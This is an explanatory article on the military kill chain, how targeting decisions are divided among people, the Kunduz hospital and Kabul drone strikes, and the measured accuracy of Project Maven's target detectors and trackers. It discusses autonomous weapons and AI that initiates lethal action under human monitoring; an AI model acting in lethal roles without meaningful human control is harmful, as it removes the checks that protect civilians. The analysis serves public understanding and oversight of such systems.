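# The military kill chain and human control: what changes when finding, tracking, choosing and striking targets is automated

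## What are the steps of the kill chain?

The kill chain is the sequence of steps by which armed forces attack a target. The United States military divides it into six steps, abbreviated F2T2EA: find the target, fix its identity and position, track it, target it (choose a means of attack and obtain approval), engage it, and assess the result. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines each step by what it receives and what it must produce. The U.S. Air Force has since updated that publication, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). Despite the name, the Air Force also applies these steps to airdrops and information operations.

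Each step works on what the step before it produced, so an error that nobody catches early becomes the starting point for everyone later.

| Step | Question | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Is there something here that may be a target? | Commanders' priorities, a plan for where to point sensors, and the resulting detections | A potential target that deserves a closer look |
| Fix | What is it, and exactly where is it? | The potential target and further sensor data | An identified target with a position precise enough for an attack |
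| Track | Where is it now, and is it still the same object? | The identified target and its position | An unbroken track and an updated estimate of how long the target will stay exposed |
| Target | May we attack it, with what, and to what effect? | An identified, located and prioritised target | A chosen means of attack and approval to use it |
| Engage | Is it hostile, and does the operator have the order? | The approved option | An attack on the target |
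| Assess | Did the attack achieve what the commander wanted? | Assessment requests drawn up beforehand and new information about the target | A judgement of the result and advice on whether to attack again |

### One launcher, six steps

One example of a target is a mobile launcher, a truck that carries a ballistic missile and can drive away soon after firing it. Before one appears, commanders have made launchers a high priority and analysts have marked the valleys where crews are likely to hide them. A radar aircraft watching one of those valleys then reports a large vehicle leaving the trees. That report completes the find step, which yields only a possible target.

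The same radar return could come from a fuel tanker, so in the fix step staff turn other sensors on the vehicle, perhaps diverting a drone from another job. They want positive identification, the required degree of certainty that an object or person is a lawful military target. Evidence may come from a visual match, electronic emissions, or the coded signals friendly forces use to recognise one another. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of vehicle or aircraft it is, and, if that can be determined, what it intends to do. Staff also estimate the launcher's window of vulnerability, the time left before it fires or disappears, which determines how quickly they must complete the remaining steps.

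When the launcher drives off, the sensors follow it. A track is the record that links successive sensor readings to one object, and it allows people late in the chain to rely on an identification that someone made earlier. If the launcher enters a tunnel and three trucks come out, the link is broken, and staff may have to repeat the fix step or even the find step. Analysts can also follow a track backwards through recorded data to locate the base a vehicle came from, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan.

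The target step can take the longest because it includes most of the checks. Staff check the launcher's location against the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals, and the restricted target list, which names valid targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. They consult the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and how forces may fight. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians and match the available weapons to the desired effect. Then they present the options to whoever has engagement authority, the power to order an attack on a target.

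If that person approves, the engage step begins. The hostile identification must be confirmed again, and an operator must receive and understand the order. The operations centre monitors the attack.

Assessment starts with data from whatever recorded the impact, such as the weapon's own camera or a drone overhead. A first report, often from a single source, estimates the physical damage, typically within an hour or two of the information arriving. A second report draws on several sources. A third covers the whole system the target belonged to, here the enemy's missile force, and takes weeks or months. If no sensor is available, staff may predict the damage from the weapon's known performance, which the air force considers acceptable for all but high-priority targets. Observations can also be misleading. After the 1999 war over Kosovo, experts had to visit the sites to learn whether NATO aircraft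 had hit real vehicles or decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

Real attacks rarely keep to this order. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, and its crew may then attack without lengthy coordination. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), an essay by an American air force officer, proposed dropping "track" and "target" as separate steps. Benitez argued that anyone who has fixed a vehicle's position is already tracking it, and that approval depends on outside rules that vary between operations. The older list is more useful for examining human control because it gives approval its own step, though the shorter one may suit planners of long-range strikes.

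### The longer cycle around the chain

The launcher's fate depended on decisions that people made days or months earlier. The kill chain sits inside the joint targeting cycle, the process by which all the American services choose what to attack. A training guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists its six phases:

1. End state and commander's objectives.
2. Target development and prioritisation.
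3. Capabilities analysis.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment.
5. Mission planning and force execution.
6. Assessment.

F2T2EA belongs to phase five. Earlier, in phase two, intelligence agencies vet the information behind each known target, and staff validate the target by checking that an attack on it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law.

Deliberate targeting means attacking targets that staff studied, approved and scheduled in advance. In an air campaign, the schedule is the air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours. Each order takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so about five are usually in progress at once. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or are confirmed too late for that schedule. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) divides these into unplanned targets, which staff knew about but had not planned to act against, and unanticipated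 targets, which nobody expected.

Whether a target is deliberate or dynamic depends on whether there is time to schedule the attack. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with moving ones. For example, staff may watch a building that becomes a target only when a particular person walks in. The building is a deliberate target if the intelligence arrives early enough to schedule the attack, and a dynamic target if it arrives late. The work is essentially the same in both cases, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for it. Joint staffs can take weeks or months to develop a target, while the U.S. Army says a tactical unit may have minutes to hours.

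Ground forces divide the same work differently. The army's method is "decide, detect, deliver, assess", or D3A. The first step is to decide which targets matter, what will count as having found one, and how to attack it; the search comes second. F2T2EA has no "decide" step because those choices are made before it starts, and the army places it within the detect, deliver and assess functions.

Special operations forces use F3EAD: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate. They developed it mainly to pursue individuals who hide among civilians. Finding one person can take days or weeks, and "finish" may mean capture. The steps after "finish" are often the main effort, since documents or phones from one raid supply the leads for the next. A mistaken inference from one raid may therefore help to select the next person, whereas a mistake about a launcher more often affects only that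 target.

### From a speech to single-digit minutes

In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots tried to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers before they could launch their missiles. They largely failed, because the crews could fire and leave faster than anyone could locate them. *Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) contrasts this failure with the same air forces' success against fixed targets.

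On 18 October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, told a symposium in California that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track and target anything that moves" on the earth's surface (Fogleman 1996, *Strategic Vision and Core Competencies*). The line became an unofficial slogan, and the air force later added "engage" and "assess".

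General John Jumper, who led Air Combat Command and later the whole air force, turned the slogan into a demand for speed. During the Kosovo war, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could photograph a new site and send the images to analysts in California, who forwarded them to commanders in Italy for a decision. This took 12 minutes at best, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and Jumper wanted "single-digit minutes". Benitez recalls that the people who did the work had a standing joke that anyone trying for less than ten had "gotta be crazy".

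Slow equipment explained only part of the delay. In the same war, more than a dozen governments voted on possible targets, and approval took 14 days on average. Efforts to shorten the chain therefore addressed both equipment and approvals. Major General Daniel Leaf, then in charge of the air force's operational requirements, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that on one training flight, pilots following spoken directions needed about ten minutes to see the target. On another, pilots with a data link that sent the target's position and description straight to the cockpit needed less than a minute. Arming the Predator drone removed the wait for a bomber to arrive. Leaf also wanted target clearances and rules of engagement settled before take-off. Unlike the other changes, advance clearance moves a human judgement to a time when less is known about the particular target.

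In 2000 Jumper imagined software that would bring a planner to "the 90th percentile of certainty" about which aircraft and weapons to send, and then prompt for a decision on whether to go ahead.

By 2003 the last part of the chain was fast. On 7 April, at about 2 p.m., a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48 and its bombs had hit by 3:00, according to Benitez, who adds that such timings later became routine. The speed of the strike did not help establish whether Hussein was in the building. He survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

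### Three legal duties

The law of war imposes three duties on an attacker, however little time there is.

Distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. A house is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if the enemy runs a command post from it and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Bombing a neighbourhood merely because fighters may be somewhere in it is indiscriminate and unlawful.

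Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of an armoured vehicle parked at a school. The vehicle is a military objective, but commanders must still weigh the likely injuries and consider another weapon. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The judgement also depends on what the attacker expects before the strike, so it can be no better than the information from the find, fix and track steps.

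Precautions in attack are the practical measures combatants use to carry out the other two duties. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) summarises the rule as requiring combatants to take all feasible precautions, including warnings, to limit harm to civilians. The rule comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts its definition of a military objective as customary law.

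For the launcher, distinction matters most in the fix and engage steps, and proportionality matters most in the target step. Precautions apply at every step. Keeping a camera on the truck until impact is one such precaution, if someone is watching and can still stop the weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe what control a person has over a machine's attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can approve or stop the attack.

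A missile with almost the same hardware can have a person in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, depending on what it is permitted to do. Benitez imagined a weapon that leaves the aircraft first and locates its target afterwards. If it sends back its evidence and waits for approval, a person is in the loop. If a commander granted approval before launch and the weapon finishes the chain without further input, the person is out of the loop. If a supervisor has a few seconds' notice and an abort button, the person is on the loop.

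The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. This matters now because an unpublished April 2026 revision of US joint targeting doctrine reportedly covers "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (Wondrasek, 2026, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*).

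All three phrases concern the moment of attack and don't specify who found the target, who identified it, or who will judge the damage. Lundgren and Wood therefore argue that a definition should state how much autonomy a system has and in which functions. They point out that the Defense Department's definition covers landmines and missile interceptors, and could even include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda, so it reveals little about any one system. They offer the six steps of F2T2EA as one way to list the functions. Even a single step may need dividing, because software used in "find" might gather data, interpret it, or flag people and objects as hostile.

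Their main example compares two systems. One automatically tracks a target that a person has already identified from their own understanding of the situation. The other finds a target unaided and then hands the tracking to a person. Lundgren and Wood judge the first much less troubling, and add that full autonomy in engagement and assessment raises concerns of its own. They don't argue for this ranking at length, but the order of the chain supports it. In the first system, a person has decided what the object is, and the software only has to follow it. In the second, the person starts from the machine's answer to the hardest question, what the object is, and may have no independent grounds for doubting it. The first system keeps its advantage only while it follows the right object. If the software switches from the launcher to the truck beside it, the system will treat the truck as the target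 the person identified.

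## Which decisions have people traditionally kept?

In a conventional air operation, people decide what an object is, what destroying it would be worth, how much civilian harm is acceptable, and whether to attack. One person seldom makes all of these decisions, and the pilot who releases the bomb may make none of them. Machines have long handled detection, navigation and homing.

### Who decides what

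The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof spoke to more than fifty military practitioners about how NATO forces choose targets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a process that starts when the North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Analysts study how the parts of each set depend on one another. Staff vet and validate the individual targets, and a board that includes legal and political advisers then presents them to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work.

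| Person | Judgement | What the person relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | What the object is and how the enemy uses it | Sensor data and reports |
| Target developer | Which objects to propose, and what attacking each would achieve | The analyst's identification |
| Legal adviser | Whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement | The target file and the estimate of civilian harm |
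| Holder of engagement authority | Whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm, and whether to attack | The file, the estimate and the staff's advice |
| Pilot or weapon operator | Whether conditions still allow the attack, and when to release the weapon | Coordinates, a description and a clearance from others |

The commander decides whether to strike, with advice from a lawyer. Which commander holds engagement authority depends partly on how many civilians are nearby. A senior officer usually keeps the decision if the risk to civilians is high, but commanders may let the pilot strike without asking again if it is low.

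The squadron that flies the mission is supposed to check the data it receives. However, the U.S. Air Force tells planners to verify individual figures, such as coordinates and impact angles, when direct electronic transfer is impossible or fails, and planners largely trust data that transfers successfully.

Machines have mostly taken over tasks with a measurable right answer. A radar detects an object and measures its distance, a navigation computer works out an aircraft's position, and a homing missile steers towards heat or a radar reflection. Some aircraft release flares against incoming missiles automatically once the crew has flicked a consent switch at the start of the mission, and some air defences can fire by themselves. Planners also use software. Ekelhof describes one program that calculates how effective a weapon would be and another, called DCiDE, that estimates collateral damage,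 the unintended harm to civilians and their property.

Positive identification is harder to automate because it involves deciding how much certainty is enough. A radar can measure a vehicle's speed, but someone must judge whether the evidence that it is a missile launcher is strong enough to justify killing the people inside.

### No-strike lists and damage estimates

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets American policy for two planning procedures meant to protect civilians.

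A no-strike list records the positions of protected places, and planners check each proposed aim point against it. This safeguard fails if a place is missing from the list, if its recorded position is wrong, or if nobody does the check.

Suppose planners want to bomb a weapons store beside a block of flats. To estimate the collateral damage, they work out how far the blast and fragments would reach, which civilian buildings lie within that distance, and how many people are likely to be there at that hour. If the estimate is high, they consider a smaller bomb, a different angle or a different time, and estimate again. The commander then weighs the final estimate against the military advantage.

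The estimate informs the commander's decision but doesn't determine it. The French military's doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls the method a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. American commanders once had a numerical limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and needed approval from higher up if planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than that. The United States removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

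Even a careful estimate of civilian casualties counts only the people planners believe are civilians. If analysts mistake a family's car for a bomber's, they count the driver as the target, so the mistake can make the estimate too low.

### A pilot who never sees the target

*Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, gives the example of an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, a damage estimate and a recommended weapon.

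In this mission, the find step means flying to preset coordinates. In the fix step, the pilot would normally confirm the target, but cloud hides it, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who approved the target. The track step takes little work because the compound can't move. Before take-off, the staff made the legal and military judgements required in the target step. In the engage step, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite signals. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

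A pilot on a dynamic mission may know even less, because controllers pass on only what an effective attack requires. The pilot may not even know the type of target.

Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argues that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, doesn't exercise human control in any real sense. Ekelhof thinks control is spread over everyone who sets objectives, develops targets, estimates harm and approves attacks, so one should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, rather than look only at the pilot. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that a weapon that performs targeting tasks without direct human input can often be lawful if people follow steps like these and still decide when and how to use it.

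Ekelhof's account of distributed control fits the practice better than the idea that one person controls an attack by deciding when to fire. It also implies that software that isn't part of any weapon can weaken human control by changing what analysts and planners pass on. A weakness of distributed control is that each person depends on checks that someone else was supposed to make, as an American attack on a hospital showed.

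### Kunduz, October 2015

On 28 September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan. The next day Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) sent the coordinates of its trauma hospital there to several American and NATO headquarters. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list for eleven months.

On the night of 2 October an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles its target while firing, took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack. The crew left without the usual briefing or the no-strike information. A headquarters emailed them the hospital's location, but the aircraft's communications system failed before the email arrived. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the headquarters didn't confirm that the crew had received the email or try another way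 to reach them.

Afghan troops wanted air support for a planned raid on a former intelligence headquarters that they believed insurgents held. The gunship had moved about eight miles away to avoid a missile. Its crew received the correct coordinates, but the sensors were less accurate at that distance and pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target. They asked the air controller on the ground whether this was the right compound. The controller, who could not see it, consulted the ground commander and the Afghans and said yes. When the crew reported nine men there, the controller declared them hostile.

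The crew had a chance to correct the mistake when the gunship moved back over the city, a crew member re-entered the coordinates, and the sensors pointed to the right building. The crew now had two candidate buildings and asked for a description. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly fitted the hospital. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, later explained in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that the crew trusted the description over the coordinates. One sensor operator complained that the controller was "being very vague". The crew saw no hostile act at the hospital.

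About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but didn't notice the match. Firing began at 2:08 a.m. The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and fired 211 rounds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. MSF began alerting officials at 2:19, but the firing continued for almost twenty more minutes, until about 2:38. Campbell said that the gunship had already stopped firing when commanders understood the mistake, but U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* credits the ground commander with halting the attack.

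The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the final toll at 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The investigators found that the ground commander had no authority to order the attack and had relied on Afghan reports without positive identification. The ground commander claimed to be defending an Afghan convoy under fire, but the convoy was about nine kilometres from where the commander placed it, and nobody was attacking it. Because the gunship's crew could see this, the investigators also judged the aircraft commander's decision to fire unreasonable.

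Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military did not call the attack a war crime, a label it said is typically reserved for intentional acts. It took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from retraining and reprimands to removal from command, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). The military also began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off.

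At Kunduz, the people who could see the building didn't know what it was, the officer who ordered the attack couldn't see it, and headquarters staff, who could have identified it, had no video from the aircraft. Together they had enough information to prevent the attack, but nobody combined it in time.

### Kabul, August 2021

In late August 2021, American forces were evacuating people through Kabul airport, where bombers had recently attacked. On 29 August, a team in Qatar assigned to stop further attacks mistook the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi for a threat and followed his car around the city, as described in Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

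During the eight hours of surveillance, someone loaded a package into the car, and analysts wrongly concluded that it contained explosives, according to military documents reported by The New York Times and cited by Truthout. A drone then fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians: Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin, and five other children aged between two and seven. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, has named all ten.

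Some of the military personnel involved learned within about 20 minutes that civilians might be dead. Within three hours, analysts believed that the strike had killed three children, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Although the assess step had quickly produced evidence of an error, the Pentagon publicly defended the strike as a success for almost three weeks, until General Frank McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, called it a "tragic mistake" on 17 September.

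Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, which the team had missed. Said pointed out that the review had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had hours. That December, Baldor (2021) reported in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* that the Pentagon had disciplined nobody.

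The protective procedures would have been less useful in Kabul than in Kunduz, because a no-strike list can't name every private car and the damage estimate depended on the belief that Ahmadi was an attacker. The analysts watched him for eight hours, but this didn't help because their first mistake shaped how they interpreted what they saw.

### Could machines do better?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before firing. It doesn't get tired or angry, it can combine data from many sensors quickly, and its designers can try to stop it from discarding data that contradict its earlier assessment. Arkin claims only that such a machine might make fewer unlawful attacks than people do, not that it would be perfect.

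The two cases give this argument some support. The American troops at Kunduz had been fighting for nearly five days with little rest, and confirmation bias contributed to the deaths in Kabul. But the cases show only that people fail, and a machine could fail for the same reasons. If its designers had programmed it to rely on the ground commander's description, it too might have fired on the hospital. If they had trained it to treat a carefully handled package as a sign of a bomb, it might have flagged Ahmadi's car.

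A common reply to Arkin is that an average error rate doesn't show who could notice an unusual error. Suppose people wrongly attack 20 objects in every 1,000 and a machine wrongly attacks 10. The machine has the better average, but all ten of its errors might come from one flaw, such as failing to recognise a hospital without a red cross on its roof. Every copy of the machine would then repeat the error until someone noticed the pattern. The people supervising it might not notice, particularly if they had come to accept its output because of its good record (automation bias).

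This reply doesn't prove that people should make every decision. At Kunduz a crew member had doubts, but the attack went ahead. A person's doubt protects civilians only if that person can get better information or refuse to fire. Still, the average alone can't justify removing the person. A military that wants to do so should also be able to show how it would detect the machine's rare errors and who could stop an attack in time.

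In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do.

Some automation can reduce errors while leaving the decision to people. A program that compared each target's coordinates with the no-strike list could have warned the Bagram headquarters before the gunship fired, if the program had received the coordinates in a usable form. The staff would still have had to stop the attack themselves, within about a minute.

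## What goes wrong when software finds and tracks targets?

Software can easily compare coordinates with a no-strike list because each comparison has an exact answer. Recognising a missile launcher in a photograph is harder because the software produces only an estimate, and somebody has to decide how strong that estimate must be before anyone acts on it.

### Scores and thresholds

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A detector is a program that uses these numbers to score each object it picks out. To build one that finds launchers, engineers collect images in which people have marked every launcher, then adjust the program's internal values until launchers score near 1 and everything else scores near 0. Training a single algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist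 Katrina Manson's book on American military AI. Detectors for radar or radio signals work in much the same way, but use measurements such as frequency and pulse length instead of brightness and colour.

The software scores each object on a scale, so someone has to set a threshold, the lowest score at which it reports a target. Suppose a launcher parked in the open scores 0.95, a launcher under camouflage netting scores 0.70 and a fuel tanker scores 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the software reports the first launcher and misses the second. With a threshold of 0.6, it reports both launchers and the tanker. Because the tanker scores higher than the netted launcher, no threshold catches both launchers without also reporting the tanker. Better training might separate the scores, but moving the threshold only trades missed targets for false positives, which are harmless objects reported as targets.

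The person who chooses the software's threshold makes part of the judgement behind positive identification before anyone has seen the particular vehicle. That person may be an engineer who will never take part in an attack.

Two measures describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of real targets that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. A detector that reports every vehicle on a road where few are targets has perfect recall but very low precision.

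### Fifty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through a region and 50 of them are launchers. A detector catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore reports 45 of the 50 launchers, along with 199 of the 9,950 other vehicles. Of its 244 reports, 45 are right, a precision of about 18 per cent.

The cause is the low base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers. Harmless vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to 1, so even if the software mistakes only a small share of them for launchers, the false reports outnumber the correct ones.

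For 90 per cent of its reports to be right, the detector could make only five false reports alongside the 45 correct ones. Five out of 9,950 is about 0.05 per cent, so the false-positive rate would have to fall to a fortieth of its original value. If the engineers achieved this by raising the threshold, recall would probably fall too. If the detector caught only 30 launchers, it could make only about three false reports and still meet the 90 per cent target.

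| Case | Launchers reported | Other vehicles reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.05% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| A second, independent sensor must agree | about 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Original detector, but half the vehicles are launchers | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

The third case resembles what staff do in the fix step. If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the 199 false reports, or about four. But if it is another camera looking at the same tanker from the same side, it may well make the same mistake, so its agreement adds very little evidence.

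In the last case, the same software has the same error rates, but its precision rises to 98 per cent because launchers are common. A detector can therefore do very well when tested on an army's vehicle park and badly on a public road, where launchers are rare.

Accuracy, the figure that armed forces and companies quote most often, can hide all of this. The original detector classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 98 per cent, but a program that never reported anything would score 99.5 per cent.

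A precision of 18 per cent may still be acceptable in the find step, which only has to pick out candidates for analysts to check. They would have 244 vehicles to examine instead of 10,000. If the same reports went straight to a weapon, more than four attacks in five would hit the wrong vehicle.

### Project Maven's record

Project Maven, which began in April 2017, is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to automate the find step. Its first task was to search drone video, because American forces were recording far more than their analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a conversation with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Manson describes a case in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

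The first results varied widely. In December 2017 the team sent an algorithm to the Middle East to search video from small ScanEagle drones. After a week it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Special operations troops in Somalia received Maven's software at about the same time, found it useless and disconnected it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after a contractor had helped the troops use it. During one raid, though, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

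These results don't necessarily conflict. "More than half wrong" describes precision, while the 80 per cent may be the share of objects the software labelled correctly. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as the one in the launcher example did.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that the success rate of detection models fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A detector learns whatever distinguishes the marked objects from the rest of its training images, which in Afghanistan could include their contrast with the desert. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Engineers collected new images, including some of the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and retrained the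 algorithms overnight. Later upgrades helped Ukrainian forces identify mobile missile launchers, according to Saul David in the *Literary Review*.

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 appear to be the newest public comparison of Maven with human analysts. Maven identified targets correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts, as Air Force Times reported in March 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 60 per cent figure describes older software. The sharp falls in unfamiliar conditions are more likely to recur, because an army can't collect images of a war before it happens.

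The software may also give no warning that it has reached such conditions. In 2021 the U.S. Air Force tested an experimental program that looked for missiles. It performed well until testers changed the angle from which the sensor viewed them. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's success rate was then closer to 25 per cent, although it estimated 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Requiring a minimum confidence score gives little protection here because the wrong answers have high scores too.

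An enemy can also create difficult conditions on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage lowers a real target's score, so the software usually misses it. A decoy causes a false detection, and raising the threshold doesn't remove it because a good wooden launcher scores as high as a real one. A detector that works from aerial photographs has no better evidence than the analysts who couldn't tell decoys from vehicles in Kosovo.

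The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the American government, took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. MeriTalk reports that the agency has since adopted formal criteria for judging such models and accredited two. But an official involved in running the detection models told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was their speed, and that the delay had improved by 80 per cent over that time. A faster detector with the same precision produces its false reports sooner and leaves people less time to check each one.

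A system can also identify an object correctly but get its location wrong. Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said "You can detect all you want," but without a precise location "you have a problem" (GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*). The gunship crew at Kunduz did not have a precise location for its target.

Evidence that image recognition finds vehicles does not show that it has saved civilians. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team claimed the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the project. A detector might have noticed the children whom the strike team missed two minutes before launch, but it is less clear that it would have corrected the original misinterpretation of Zemari Ahmadi's car and the package.

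Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. American strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia both rose after the software arrived there. American policy on strikes also changed, as Bureau of AI notes in its summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, so this doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise. More strikes would also produce more deaths even if the share of mistaken strikes stayed the same.

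In the Syrian case, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound, and a ground commander then called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying a farm labourer and two friends. The friends died and the labourer lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The order of events doesn't establish that the detection led to the attack. If it did, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it.

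Some American planners would accept weaker detectors at sea. Manson says they have argued that in a war with China, commanders could declare a stretch of water hostile after giving civilian ships time to leave. An algorithm would then only need to detect that something was there, even if it couldn't identify the ship or might lose track of it. In the terms of the launcher example, the planners are counting on a high base rate. Their argument depends on the civilians having left, but a fishing crew that never heard the declaration might still be there.

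### Following one truck among many

After the fix step, a tracker has to keep the identification attached to the right object. It uses the object's last known position, speed and direction to predict where the object will be at the next reading. It then looks for a reading near that point, adds it to the track and predicts again. When several objects are in view, it normally chooses the set of matches that puts the readings as close as possible to the predictions.

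Tracking works well when readings are frequent and objects are far apart. A launcher driving at 54 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in ten seconds. If the next reading comes after a minute, the launcher could be 900 metres down the road, or on a side road, and several other trucks may be close enough for the software to mistake one of them for the launcher.

Suppose the launcher is 60 metres ahead of a fuel tanker, and both are doing 54 kilometres an hour when they pass under trees. The next reading comes ten seconds later. Measuring from the launcher's last position, the tracker predicts that the launcher will be 150 metres along the road and the tanker 90. But under the trees the launcher brakes and the tanker overtakes it, so the launcher is now at 95 metres and the tanker at 145.

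The tracker assigns the reading at 145 metres to the launcher's track and the reading at 95 metres to the tanker's, because each is only five metres from that track's predicted position. The correct matches would each be 55 metres off. The "launcher" label now follows the tanker, and the tanker's label follows the launcher, but the operator's screen shows two smooth, unbroken tracks.

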